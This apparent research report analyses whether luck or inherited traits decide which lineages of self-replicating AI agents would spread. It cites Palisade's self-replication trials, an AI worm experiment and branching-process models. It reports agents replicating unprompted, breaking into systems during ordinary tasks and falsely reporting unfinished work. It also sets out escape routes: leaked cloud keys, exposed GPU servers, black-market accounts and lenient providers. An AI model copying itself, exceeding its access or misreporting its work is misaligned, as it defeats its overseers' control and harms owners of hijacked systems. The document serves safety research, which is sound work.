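*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaks, gives much larger figures. It counts 28.6 million new keys, passwords and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, of which 1,275,105 were for AI services. Few of these would give access to a GPU, since the total includes credentials for databases, search tools and many other things.

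Estimates of how long keys last also vary. Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months, but cloud keys for less, perhaps because some providers automatically detect and disable them. GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that had been valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% a year later. A forecast that applied GitGuardian's figures to cloud accounts would probably overestimate how long they stay usable.

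Keys can vary widely in what they give access to. The 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found opened 9,720 code repositories, but one token accounted for 3,496 of them and some opened none. Cloud keys, which give access to computers, could be just as unequal because of differences in permissions and spending limits. Access to code can also lead to access to computers. SiliconANGLE reports that an attacker used an exposed GitHub token in April to start high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that suspected China-linked hackers installed an open-weight model inside clouds they had already entered. The intruders in both cases were people, but the cases show that a compromised cloud account can supply the hardware a copy needs.

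### Stolen accounts and lenient providers

A stolen account with an AI company gives access to that company's models but doesn't normally allow uploading other weights, so it would help an agent reproduce only if the agent already ran on one of those models. The new copy would then need only a small computer for its agent software and prompt, but the company could cut off its access to the model.

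Demir and colleagues found 181 working OpenAI keys. Surveys of websites miss the accounts that criminals steal and sell privately, and evidence about those accounts is only indirect. According to SecurityBrief, Google found that average black-market prices for AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026. A market changes the role of luck because an agent with money could buy access instead of having to find it, though how the agent got the money would then matter.

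Stolen accounts stay usable until somebody notices. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells security products, and two striking cases are weak evidence of the typical loss, but they suggest how much stolen accounts can differ. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one 80 GB GPU costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, $25,000 would pay for roughly 17 to 34 of them for a month, and $1 million for about 700 to 1,400.

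Agents could also rent machines openly from providers that barely check who their customers are. Nobody can count these providers by scanning the internet, because a scan does not reveal how a company verifies identities. The exposed servers that Xu and colleagues found were spread over 4,465 separate networks, which suggests there are many companies to examine, but any figure for lenient providers is an assumption.

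In 2025 Black and colleagues reported that AI models struggled to pass identity checks, so lenient providers could matter a great deal to an agent with that weakness. One such provider could serve every agent that could pay, and the limit would then be money rather than the number of providers. At Palisade's prices, one suitable GPU would cost about $730 to $1,460 a month, and an agent that earned this much would not need to break into anything. An agent might get the money through skill, or it might happen to start on a machine that held someone's payment details.

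### From exposed machines to usable ones

A funnel calculation starts with a large count of machines and removes those that fail each requirement. The one below uses Ollama servers and an agent with a 27-billion-parameter model. The last three shares are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method, because no survey described here measures them.

| Requirement | Share kept | Basis | Servers left |
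|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at some point during the year | – | Measured | 152,137 |
| Open on the final day | 10.6% | Measured | 16,059 |
| Long-lived (seen on 90 days or more) | 42% | Calculated from measurements | About 6,700 |
| Enough GPU memory and disk space | 10% | Assumed | About 670 |
| Lets the agent run its own weights and software | 20% | Assumed | About 134 |
| Has spare capacity, and the owner does not soon notice | 50% | Assumed | About 67 |

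The result is very uncertain. Doubling all three assumed shares gives about 540 servers, and halving them gives about eight. Multiplying the shares also assumes that the requirements are independent, which may be wrong. If owners of expensive GPUs watch them more closely, for example, fewer servers would meet both requirements.

The number of useful leaked keys shrinks in a similar way. If we assume that 20% of the 385 cloud keys allowed their holder to start new machines, and that 25% of those keys belonged to accounts that could rent suitable GPUs, only about 19 keys would be useful.

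Useful keys would also have unequal capacity, which strengthens drift if the first lineage to reach a key's account uses all of that capacity. Suppose one of the 19 keys could pay for half of all the copies and the other 18 could each pay for an equal share of the rest. Whichever lineage found the largest key first would immediately have half the population. The equivalent number of equal keys is 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of copies that key i can pay for. Here the sum is 0.25 + 18 × (0.5/18)², or about 0.264, so the 19 keys would produce as much drift as about four equal ones.

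With 67 equal servers, the typical error in a type's share is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 540 servers and 18 points for eight. A complete takeover in one round, as with the two dandelion patches, would be extremely unlikely with 67. But luck could still hide a moderate difference in skill. If type A has a 55% chance of winning each server, the less capable type B will still win most of the 67 about one time in five. With 6,700 servers, B would practically never win most of them.

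Air and colleagues at Palisade also think that usable machines are scarce. In May 2026 they judged that the "primary bottleneck" for self-replication outside the laboratory was probably finding GPU servers that open-weight models could reach and break into. They did not test this, because they told their agents which server to attack and made it easy to break into. The bottleneck could ease, since they expect capable models to need less hardware and GPU servers to become more common. More skilful agents would also be able to exploit servers that earlier ones could not.

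### Searching for openings

Software can search for usable servers and credentials instead of relying on chance to reach them. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that the security company Symantec had caught a malicious agent designed to find exposed AI models and use them at their owners' expense. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was not rogue, because human attackers had built and launched it. Symantec obtained the instructions through a decoy that did not carry out the agent's commands, so the case shows that attackers are attempting this kind of search, but not how often it succeeds.

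Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that searching can make up for a bad start. They scanned every public address of the most widely used kind daily from a single location. Anyone with the same equipment and an ordinary connection could have built much the same list elsewhere, so an agent would not have to start near an exposed server to learn that it exists. But an agent on a locked network could not run such a search, and a list of addresses does not show which servers have powerful GPUs. Luck would still affect which servers an agent tried first and whether a rival had already taken them.

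Elzer and colleagues found that 65% of the addresses that visited their four decoy servers contacted only one of them, and 8% contacted all four. These figures may overstate how much searchers differed in what they found, because a searcher that spreads its requests over many addresses looks like many separate visitors. But if most of the addresses did belong to separate searchers, those searchers were finding different subsets of the available servers, which leaves more room for chance.

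The other difficulty for the luck thesis is that many openings need only common skills. Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems during tests. Agents in such incidents relied on stolen logins, exposed keys and other weaknesses that human hackers have used for decades. Some did so during ordinary work. One agent, asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, began testing for security flaws when it met an obstacle. If most capable agents can exploit the same weaknesses, and will look for them without being told to, an agent that misses one opening can try the next.

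This counts against the luck thesis only to the extent that it makes usable openings plentiful, and it doesn't necessarily favour the trait thesis, because a weakness that every agent can exploit gives no type an advantage. If only a few machines with suitable GPUs can be reached through such weaknesses, equally skilled agents are again in the position of Bourrat's seeds. If there are thousands, luck will tend to even out, and small differences in speed or reliability will show in the results.

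The number of usable openings also depends partly on an agent's traits, because types differ in which openings they can use. Suppose a second type runs on a smaller model, for which 40% of the long-lived servers have enough memory instead of 10%. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would have about 270 usable servers instead of 67. Bourrat made his two types of seed equally able to grow, so only where they landed could make their outcomes differ. Real agents would differ in how much memory they need, which defences they can overcome and whether they can pay rent, so some would have usable openings where others had none.

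## Measuring success across models, targets and repeated runs

An agent can reach a usable opening and still fail to copy itself, which may be due to its traits, the difficulty of the target server, or chance. Three comparisons help separate these causes. Running different models against one target shows the effect of traits, and running one model against different targets shows the effect of the target's difficulty. Running one model against the same target many times shows how much results vary by chance.

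Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much results differ because it can be split into parts that sum to the total. A single attempt produces one copy or none, and if the chance of success is p, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose model A copies itself in 60% of attempts on one target and 40% on another, while model B does so in 50% and 10%. With equal numbers of attempts for each pairing of model and target, the overall success rate is 40% and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

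Model A averages 50% and model B 30%, each 10 percentage points from the overall rate, so the difference between models contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total variance. The targets average 55% and 25%, which contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, or 9%. Another 1% comes from an interaction between model and target, because B's success rate falls more than A's on the harder target. The remaining 85% is variation among runs of the same model on the same target, even though A succeeds more often than B on both targets.

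None of the experiments below crossed several models with several targets in this way, so the parts have to be estimated from different experiments.

### Different models on the same target

The most detailed results come from Palisade, where Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 attempts. In each run, an agent in one isolated computing environment targeted another that held a deliberately insecure web application. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to take control of the target and set up a working model and agent software there, then did not intervene.

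The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four concerned the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control of the server. The other four concerned copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success if it reached the last milestone, even if the new copy never attacked anything.

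The table gives the results for the first target. Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and the numbers in their names (122B, 35B, 27B) are parameter counts in billions. Anthropic makes the Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Gained control (refusals excluded) | Working copy (refusals excluded) | Refused | Working copy (all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) | 62% | 7% |
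| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0 of 25 (0%) | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 29 of 36 (81%) | 10% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 0 of 47 (0%) | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 0 of 85 (0%) | 33% | 0% |
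| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 12 of 36 (33%) | 56% | 15% |

All six closed models took control of the server in more than 90% of the runs in which they did not refuse. The large differences between them arose during installation. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% over three releases between May 2025 and February 2026.

Among the open-weight models, the ranking depends on which milestone is measured. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained control more often than Qwen3.6-27B, but it turned only 4 of its 25 break-ins into working copies, compared with 16 of 28 for Qwen3.6-27B. An investigator who ranked the two by how often they gained control would wrongly conclude that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was better at copying itself.

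The closed models' agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because they had no access to their own weights, so their figures do not measure reproductive success as defined here. All 29 of Opus 4.6's successes, for example, produced Qwen models. Air and colleagues use these runs to estimate what open-weight models might manage as they catch up. The closed models also used different agent software and did the whole job in one session, while the open-weight models handed the copying to a second agent, so a gap between the two groups may not come from the weights.

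The comparison also depends on how refusals are counted. Leaving them out shows what an agent can do when it tries, but counting them as failures is better for estimating how many copies a type of agent would leave, since an agent that refuses leaves none. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie at 33% when refusals are left out, but score 27% and 15% when refusals count as failures. The refusals were also inconsistent and depended on how the prompt described the task, so neither of the lower scores is a fixed property of the model's weights.

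Evidence is mixed on whether models would try to copy themselves without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on realistic work tasks. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

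*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler comparison from Fudan University in Shanghai. The 32 systems tested all used the same agent software, and each tried to copy its own weights to another machine. The researchers supplied the login details, so the agents did not have to break in. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven.

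Most of those models date from 2024, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern across models is still informative. Success rates had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, so these scores statistically account for about half of their variance (0.69² ≈ 0.48). With only ten trials, however, a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to copy themselves.

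AISI's *RepliBench* tests the component skills separately, with 65 tasks in 20 families. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families on a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model can reach 50% on this measure even if it fails most attempts. If attempts are independent, it needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. AISI also found that models sometimes quietly avoided tasks, for instance by reporting work they had not done, which makes it hard to tell inability from unwillingness.

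An AISI report from December 2025, which Air and colleagues cite, shows measured self-replication capability rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Those figures describe how models improved over time, but estimating S requires knowing how much success would vary among agents running at the same moment.

### How much of the variation lies between models

The two Qwen3.6 models are the best pair for estimating that share. Both copied their own weights, attacked the same target, ran on the same kind of GPU and used the same agent software. Imagine a population with equal numbers of each, in which every agent makes one attempt. Leaving out refusals, the calculation is:

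- Mean success rate: (0.333 + 0.129) / 2 = 0.231
- Variance between models: each rate is 0.102 from the mean, and 0.102² = 0.0104
- Average variance within a model: (0.333 × 0.667 + 0.129 × 0.871) / 2 = 0.1673
- Total variance: 0.0104 + 0.1673 = 0.1777, which equals 0.231 × 0.769
- Share between models: 0.0104 / 0.1777 = 0.059

Only about 6% of the variance lies between the models, although one succeeds more than two and a half times as often as the other. The other 94% lies among runs of the same model. Some of that 94% may come from traits rather than luck, because Palisade used 22 versions of the prompt across its experiments, and this report counts the starting prompt as part of an agent's type.

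The samples are also small. To test whether the two models really differ, one can divide the gap between their success rates by its standard error, using the pooled success rate of 20 in 79, or 0.253:

z = (0.333 − 0.129) / √(0.253 × 0.747 × (1/48 + 1/31)) ≈ 2.0

If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. This barely passes the conventional significance threshold of one in 20, and if refusals count as failures, z falls to about 1.5 and the result no longer passes. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 38 percentage points. The difference between the models would explain almost none of the variance if the gap were 3 points, and about 20% if it were 38.

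The share also depends on which models are in the population. In an equal mix of all ten models in the table, about 34% of the variance would be between models, but removing Opus 4.6 alone would reduce this to 14%. An estimate of S therefore applies to a particular mix of types, and one much better new model could make it out of date.

More attempts per agent would raise the share of variance due to differences between models, just as a longer search does. If each agent in the Qwen3.6 population made 16 independent attempts at equally difficult targets, these differences would account for about half of the variance in total copies. Real attempts may not be independent, since an agent that has misunderstood a problem may repeat the same mistake.

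### One model on different targets

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could copy themselves again. After a successful run, they saved the state of the captured server, restarted from it and gave the copy a new target, a step they call a hop. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. All rows below except the last two exclude refusals.

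| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained control of the server | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Transferred the weights | 19% | 19% | 17% |
| Working copy | 9 of 47 (19%) | 10 of 114 (9%) | 6 of 94 (6%) |
| Refused | 62% | 0% | 78% |
| Working copy, all runs | 7% | 9% | 1% |

The fall in success on later hops came after the weights had been transferred. All nine runs that transferred the weights on the first hop ended in a working copy, compared with 10 of 22 on the second and 6 of 16 on the third. The copies broke in more often on later hops and transferred the weights about as often, which suggests that each copy was not simply a little worse than its parent.

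The experiment cannot show why, because the target changed at every hop and the third hop combined results from two targets. The new servers may have been harder to set up, or the copies may have inherited a problem. Weights transfer exactly, but each agent arranged files and startup scripts in its own way, and the next agent had to work from that arrangement. Researchers would have to run an original and a copy against the same target to separate these explanations. The difference between 9% and 6% could also easily be chance (z is about 0.6).

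If refusals count as failures, success does not fall between the first and second hops. Air and colleagues attribute the high refusal rate on the third hop to the name of one of the targets, which appeared in the prompt. If they are right, a server's name greatly reduced the number of copies, even though it has nothing to do with the agent's abilities.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and completed three hops across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. If each hop had the 33% success rate this model achieved on the first target, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries. One completed chain shows that this kind of spread is possible, but isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen.

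*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of place better, because it tested one model against 33 different machines. The worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers, used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. The researchers released it from one machine into an isolated imitation of a company network, with Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a camera and a printer. Every target had at least one planted weakness. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

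The success rate for gaining full control ranged from 2.3% per attempt on the hardest machine to 100% on the easiest. If each machine counts equally, the mean is about 48%, and differences between machines account for about 30% of the variance in the outcomes of single attempts (0.076 of 0.249).

That is five times the share between the two Qwen3.6 models, but it does not show that place matters more than traits. Guan and colleagues deliberately chose varied machines, and the 34% in the Palisade data likewise depends on how varied its ten models happened to be. The range of difficulty among real openings could be wider or narrower than in either experiment.

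A machine's difficulty sometimes depended on where the worm had already been, because agents could enter some machines only with credentials they had found on others. Repeated attempts also reduced the differences between machines, so over a week a difficult target often delayed the worm instead of stopping it permanently. On one server, only about one attempt in five succeeded, but the worm captured it in roughly 9 of the 15 runs because new copies kept trying.

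### One model run repeatedly

The Toronto experiment also shows how much results vary when the model, the starting machine and the network stay essentially the same. Guan and colleagues' worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines per run (± 3.9) and copied itself to 20.4 (± 3.2). The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations (± 1.1). If the ± figures are standard deviations, as they usually are, about two-thirds of runs would end with between 17 and 24 copies.

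This is more variation than the machines' individual difficulties alone would produce. If captures were independent of one another, the paper's counts for each machine would imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the number captured, rather than 3.9. If the ± figures are standard errors or confidence intervals, the true spread is even wider. Successes probably came in clusters because an early capture helped with later ones. Each new copy was another attacker, and the copies shared any credentials they found, so early luck could compound over many rounds.

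Success varied much more between individual agents than between whole runs. Every copy has one parent, so in a run that ends with 20 copies, the 21 agents, including the original, make just under one copy each on average. Since the longest line of descent was only about five generations, some agents must have made several copies and others none. They all had the same weights, so differences between models can't explain this inequality. Some agents became slightly different by editing their own software after failures, but most of the inequality must have come from the machines they encountered, the time they had left and chance.

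The count of 20 copies also calls for caution because, in the main runs, the copies sent their requests to a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network instead of running the model on captured machines. Guan and colleagues tested full copying separately on machines with GPUs, which the agent fully controlled from the start. The agent set up both a local model and a working agent in 22 of 32 tries, compared with 30 of 32 when it could borrow an existing model. A worm that had to carry its own model would presumably have spread less reliably.

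The researchers left one run out of these results. They had accidentally packaged a file of administrator credentials with the worm, the agents found the file, and the worm spread rapidly. The team then tried to stop every agent but missed one, which still had the credentials, shared them again and started a second wave. Excluding the run was reasonable for measuring the worm's normal performance. But the luck thesis concerns this kind of event, in which an agent no better than the others finds something valuable and passes it to its descendants. An average that leaves out such events could badly underestimate the role of luck.

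### How biologists separate traits from luck

Ecologists face the same problem with animals and plants. Snyder and Ellner, in *Pluck or luck* (2018), divide the variance in lifetime reproductive success, R, using the formula behind the 6% figure above:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | x)] + Var[E(R | x)]

Here x is a trait. The last term is the variance in average success between traits. The term before it is the average variance in success among individuals that share a trait, which Snyder and Ellner call "luck". They compare the share of variance due to traits with heritability, the proportion of variation in a characteristic that is due to genes.

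They applied the method to kittiwakes, a kind of gull, whose chances of surviving and breeding differ from bird to bird. They assumed that the birds best at surviving were also best at breeding, which makes traits as influential as possible. Even so, traits accounted for only 38.9% of the variance in lifetime reproduction. Most of the variance due to luck came from how long the adults happened to live.

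Their results for a shrub and a grass from Idaho's sagebrush country are more relevant to starting places. Here x was competition from neighbouring plants where a seedling sprouted. It explained 0.3% of the variance in the shrub and 0.5% in the grass. Snyder and Ellner had expected it to explain much more, because seedlings close to a large plant of their own species usually die. A good site made a seedling much more likely to reach full size, but chance events after the second year accounted for about 86% of the variance in both species.

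This result complicates the luck thesis. Luck can dominate even if starting places hardly matter, because an individual keeps having good and bad luck throughout its life. Unlike plants, though, agents can move, so the share for agents might be larger or smaller. In the worm experiment, for example, an agent that reached a machine holding useful credentials could use them on many other machines.

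The plant example also shows a limit of the formula, which treats x the same way whether it is a gene or a patch of ground. *To Prosper, Live Long* (Snyder and Ellner, 2024) counts the location of an organism that cannot move as a trait. *The natural history of luck*, by Hernández, Ellner and colleagues, lists small-scale habitats alongside genotypes among the ways individuals differ. Because S treats location as a circumstance, anyone applying these methods to agents should calculate the effects of type and starting place separately.

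The luck term is the variation left over after measured traits are accounted for, so it also includes the effects of any trait that nobody measured. In *Partitioning variance in reproductive success, within years and across lifetimes*, Waples (2023) objects to a similar habit among biologists, who treat differences between individuals of the same age as noise. In the Palisade runs, prompt wording is a known example of such a hidden difference.

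Snyder and Ellner also work backwards from an individual's success to infer its traits. Suppose an investigator finds a successful agent that was equally likely to have run on either Qwen3.6 model. The probability that it ran on the 27-billion-parameter model is 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.129), or 72%. If the agent had failed, the probability would be 43%. One result is therefore weak evidence about the agent. In their kittiwake model, birds in the top tenth for reproduction almost always had above-average traits, but many birds with equally good traits had few chicks.

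Investigators also cannot detect different types of agent from the overall spread of results. If each agent makes one attempt, a population in which every agent has a 23% chance of success would show the same variance as the mix of two Qwen3.6 models. Biologists had tried to detect trait differences in animals by checking whether success varied more than chance would predict. Snyder and Ellner reach a similar conclusion about that method and recommend observing individuals repeatedly instead. For agents, this means recording which model each one ran and testing that model many times.

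In the 2024 paper, Snyder and Ellner report that trait variation always contributed less to the variance than chance did, and usually much less. They also found that a few individuals produce most of the offspring mainly because of chance differences in lifespan. Where breeding depends heavily on conditions, a very good year at the right time can partly substitute for a long life. Selection can still be important when traits account for a small share of the variance, because luck tends to average out across large populations (see the next section).

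### What laboratory tests leave out

If lifespan matters as much for agents as it does for animals, the existing experiments omit a major source of unequal success. A Palisade run counted as complete once the new model answered, so it did not measure how long a copy would last. The Toronto runs lasted a week, but nobody was trying to remove the worm.

Neither experiment included defenders. Air and colleagues gave each target one simple weakness and no other protection, and Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus or other defensive software. Defences could make traits matter more if only some models could get past them. They could also increase the role of luck if an agent's survival depended mainly on whether a particular administrator was paying attention.

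The agents also had little or no need to search for targets. Like Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues supplied the target in advance. The Toronto worm had to choose its targets, but every machine on its network was vulnerable and could be reached from every other.

The results can change considerably if agents must first find a server. Suppose only one agent in 20 reaches a suitable one, whichever Qwen3.6 model it runs on. The two success rates fall to 1.7% and 0.6%, and the share of variance between the models drops from 6% to about 0.2%. If one in five of the 27-billion-parameter model's agents reached a server, while the other model's rate stayed at one in 20, the share would be about 2.6%. The 6% figure therefore applies only to agents that already have a target. Estimating S for a population at large would also require data on how well each model finds one.

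## Working out when individual luck decides which lineage wins

The difference between the two Qwen3.6 models explained only about 6% of the variance in single attempts, so luck decided most of what happened to individual agents. The difference could still determine which model took over a population, because every copy inherits an advantage in the weights and benefits from it each time it tries to copy itself. Luck usually affects only one agent, and its effects roughly cancel over many agents.

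Snyder and Ellner found that luck usually dominates individual lives, but they too allow that traits may affect what happens to a whole population. A simple calculation shows how both can be true.

### How a difference between types compounds

Suppose type A succeeds in 33% of attempts and type B in 13%, the rates of the two Qwen3.6 models in Palisade's tests. Each agent makes one attempt per round, every agent survives, and openings never run out. After one round, one A agent and one B agent are tied 62% of the time, because both failed or both succeeded. A is ahead 29% of the time and B 9%. Watching a single pair would tell us very little about which type was better.

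With 1,000 agents of each type, the A agents make about 333 copies in the first round and the B agents about 129. Luck typically changes these totals by only 15 and 11 copies, respectively. Because the parents survive, the number of A agents grows by a factor of 1.33 each round and the number of B agents by 1.13. The table uses the unrounded success rates, 16/48 and 4/31, which give A a relative gain of 1.181 per round.

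| Rounds | A agents | B agents | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,333 | 1,129 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | about 17,800 | about 3,400 | 5 to 1 |
| 20 | about 315,000 | about 11,300 | 28 to 1 |

After 20 rounds about 97% of the agents are of type A, even though luck decided most individual attempts.

The pace depends on how often agents get to make an attempt. If only one agent in 20 reaches a suitable server each round, the growth factors fall to about 1.017 and 1.006, and A needs about 165 rounds to build the 5 to 1 lead it otherwise has after ten. Its advantage still compounds, but the other assumptions have to hold for much longer.

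### Lineages that begin with a single agent

Luck has far more influence when each lineage starts with one agent. Suppose B's founder succeeds on its first attempt and A's fails. B's lineage is now twice as large, and A's will need just over four rounds, on average, to catch up. Early luck like this multiplies all later growth. The standard deviation of an A lineage's eventual size is about 71% of the average size with one founder, and about 7% with 100 founders.

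Agents can also disappear, for instance when an administrator wipes a machine, and a small lineage can then die out altogether. Mathematicians describe this with a branching process. Each agent makes a random number of copies and then disappears, and each copy independently does the same. Let q be the probability that a lineage with one founder eventually dies out. If the founder makes j copies, all j of their lineages must die out, which has probability qʲ. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

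q = Σ pⱼ qʲ

where pⱼ is the probability of making j copies.

Suppose each agent makes 1.5 copies on average and the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The equation becomes q = e^(−1.5(1 − q)), and its solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.417. The lineage therefore survives about 58% of the time and dies out the other 42%, even though its agents are equally good at copying themselves in both cases.

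Most of a lineage's risk of extinction comes early. About 22% of founders make no copies, and these account for more than half of the lineages that die out. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, derives a limit on how long it takes for the remaining risk to become negligible. In this example, Bürger's formula shows that a lineage's chance of surviving eight generations is within 1% of its chance of surviving indefinitely.

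The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used the same reasoning in 1927 to study a single beneficial mutation. If its bearers average 1 + s offspring in a population where everyone else averages one, and s is small, the mutation escapes extinction with a probability of about 2s. A lone agent of a type with a 2% advantage would therefore found a lasting lineage only about 4% of the time. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives the more general formula 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring, and loosely compares it to a signal-to-noise ratio. The formula is only accurate for small advantages. With an average of 1.5 copies, it would give 67% instead of the correct 58%.

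### When a few agents make most of the copies

Epidemiologists have studied very unequal reproduction because some diseases spread mainly through "superspreading", in which a few infected people pass the disease to many others. *Moving beyond averages* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, 2006) expands on a model that Lloyd-Smith and others published in 2005. In this model, each infected person has their own expected number of new cases, and chance determines the actual number. If the expected numbers follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, the actual numbers follow a negative binomial distribution. Its variance is R(1 + R/k), where R is the average number of new cases and a lower k means that people spread the disease less evenly.

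For agents that average 1.5 copies, the equation for extinction is now

q = (1 + (1.5/k)(1 − q))^(−k)

With k = 0.1, the solution is q ≈ 0.932, so a lineage with one founder survives about 7% of the time. The average number of copies is the same in every row below.

| How success varies | Variance | Agents that make no copies | Lineages that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.5 | 22% | 58% |
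| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 3.75 | 40% | 33% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 24 | 76% | 7% |

The result in the middle row (k = 1) can arise without exceptional events. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues point out that k = 1 results if everyone spreads the disease at the same rate but has a constant chance of ceasing to be infectious. Agents that copied themselves at a steady pace until somebody happened to remove them would show the same pattern, so differences in lifespan alone could lower survival from 58% to 33%.

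Nobody has measured k for rogue agents, and 0.1 may be too low, but it is realistic for at least one disease. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* puts k at about 0.1 for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, which means that about 10% of infected people caused 80% of new infections.

A low k shows that success is unequal but not why, so it is not in itself evidence for the luck thesis. In the model of Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, a person's expected number of new cases reflects the person, the pathogen and the surroundings together. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure* similarly describes superspreading as needing both means and opportunity. If a few agents make most of the copies because they landed beside large GPU clusters, the inequality comes from circumstances. If it arises because those agents all run on one unusually capable model, it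 comes from a trait, and success should be much more even among agents that share that model.

Within a type, though, luck strongly influences which lineages last when k is low. Suppose A agents average 1.5 copies, B agents average 1.2, k is 0.1 for both, and each type has one founder. A's lineage survives 6.8% of the time and B's 3.2%, so both die out about 90% of the time. When exactly one lineage survives, it belongs to B, the less capable type, about 31% of the time.

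This changes quickly as the number of founders grows. With 50 of each type, B is the sole survivor only about 2% of the time. Both types survive in about 78% of cases, and A's faster growth can then take effect. Ten generations of that growth would multiply the ratio of A's numbers to B's by about nine.

### What happens when openings run out

No population can keep growing by a third every round. Suppose five A agents and five B agents start with 67 usable servers, the illustrative figure from the earlier funnel calculation, and have the original success rates of 33% and 13%. If each server holds one agent, the servers fill up after about eight rounds, with roughly 50 A agents and 13 B agents. With so few founders, luck could easily make that ratio 2.5 to 1 or 6 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1. If nobody removes any agents, the ratio stays at whatever it was when the servers filled up.

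If administrators regularly remove agents, the remaining ones compete for the servers that come free, and A can gain ground again. Smith and colleagues set out the standard rule for shares in such a population:

new share = old share × (the type's growth factor / the average growth factor)

If A starts with half the total, its share rises to 0.5 × 1.333/1.231, or 54%, after one round. Its relative gain is 1.181, the same as before. A shortage of openings therefore stops the total from growing but doesn't necessarily slow the change in shares, as long as agents keep being replaced and the shortage affects both types equally.

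### Effective population size

Replacement also lets accidents change each lineage's share of the population. Their influence depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one. In the idealised population that biologists normally use, a new generation replaces the old one all at once, and each new member gets a parent at random from the old generation.

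Nₑ is often much smaller than the number of individuals. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1931, and *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* quotes his explanation that parents may leave very different numbers of offspring "either through selection or merely accidental causes". *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives a hypothetical example of ten parents with 75 offspring in total. If five parents have ten offspring each and the other five have five each, Nₑ is about 10. If one parent has 50, another has 25 and the other eight have none, Nₑ is only 1.8.

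Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, apply the idea to habits and skills that people copy from one another. For a population of constant size N, they give

Nₑ = (N − 1)/σ²

In such a population each agent leaves one successor on average, so a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1 has a variance of 1 × (1 + 1/0.1) = 11. A population of 1,000 agents would then have an effective size of 999/11, or about 91. Deffner and colleagues also show that if only R randomly chosen individuals can pass anything on, Nₑ equals R. If only 20 of the 1,000 agents happened to be in places where they could copy themselves, drift would be as strong as in an idealised population of 20. Scarce openings, like the patches of soil in Bourrat's dandelion example, strengthen drift in this way.

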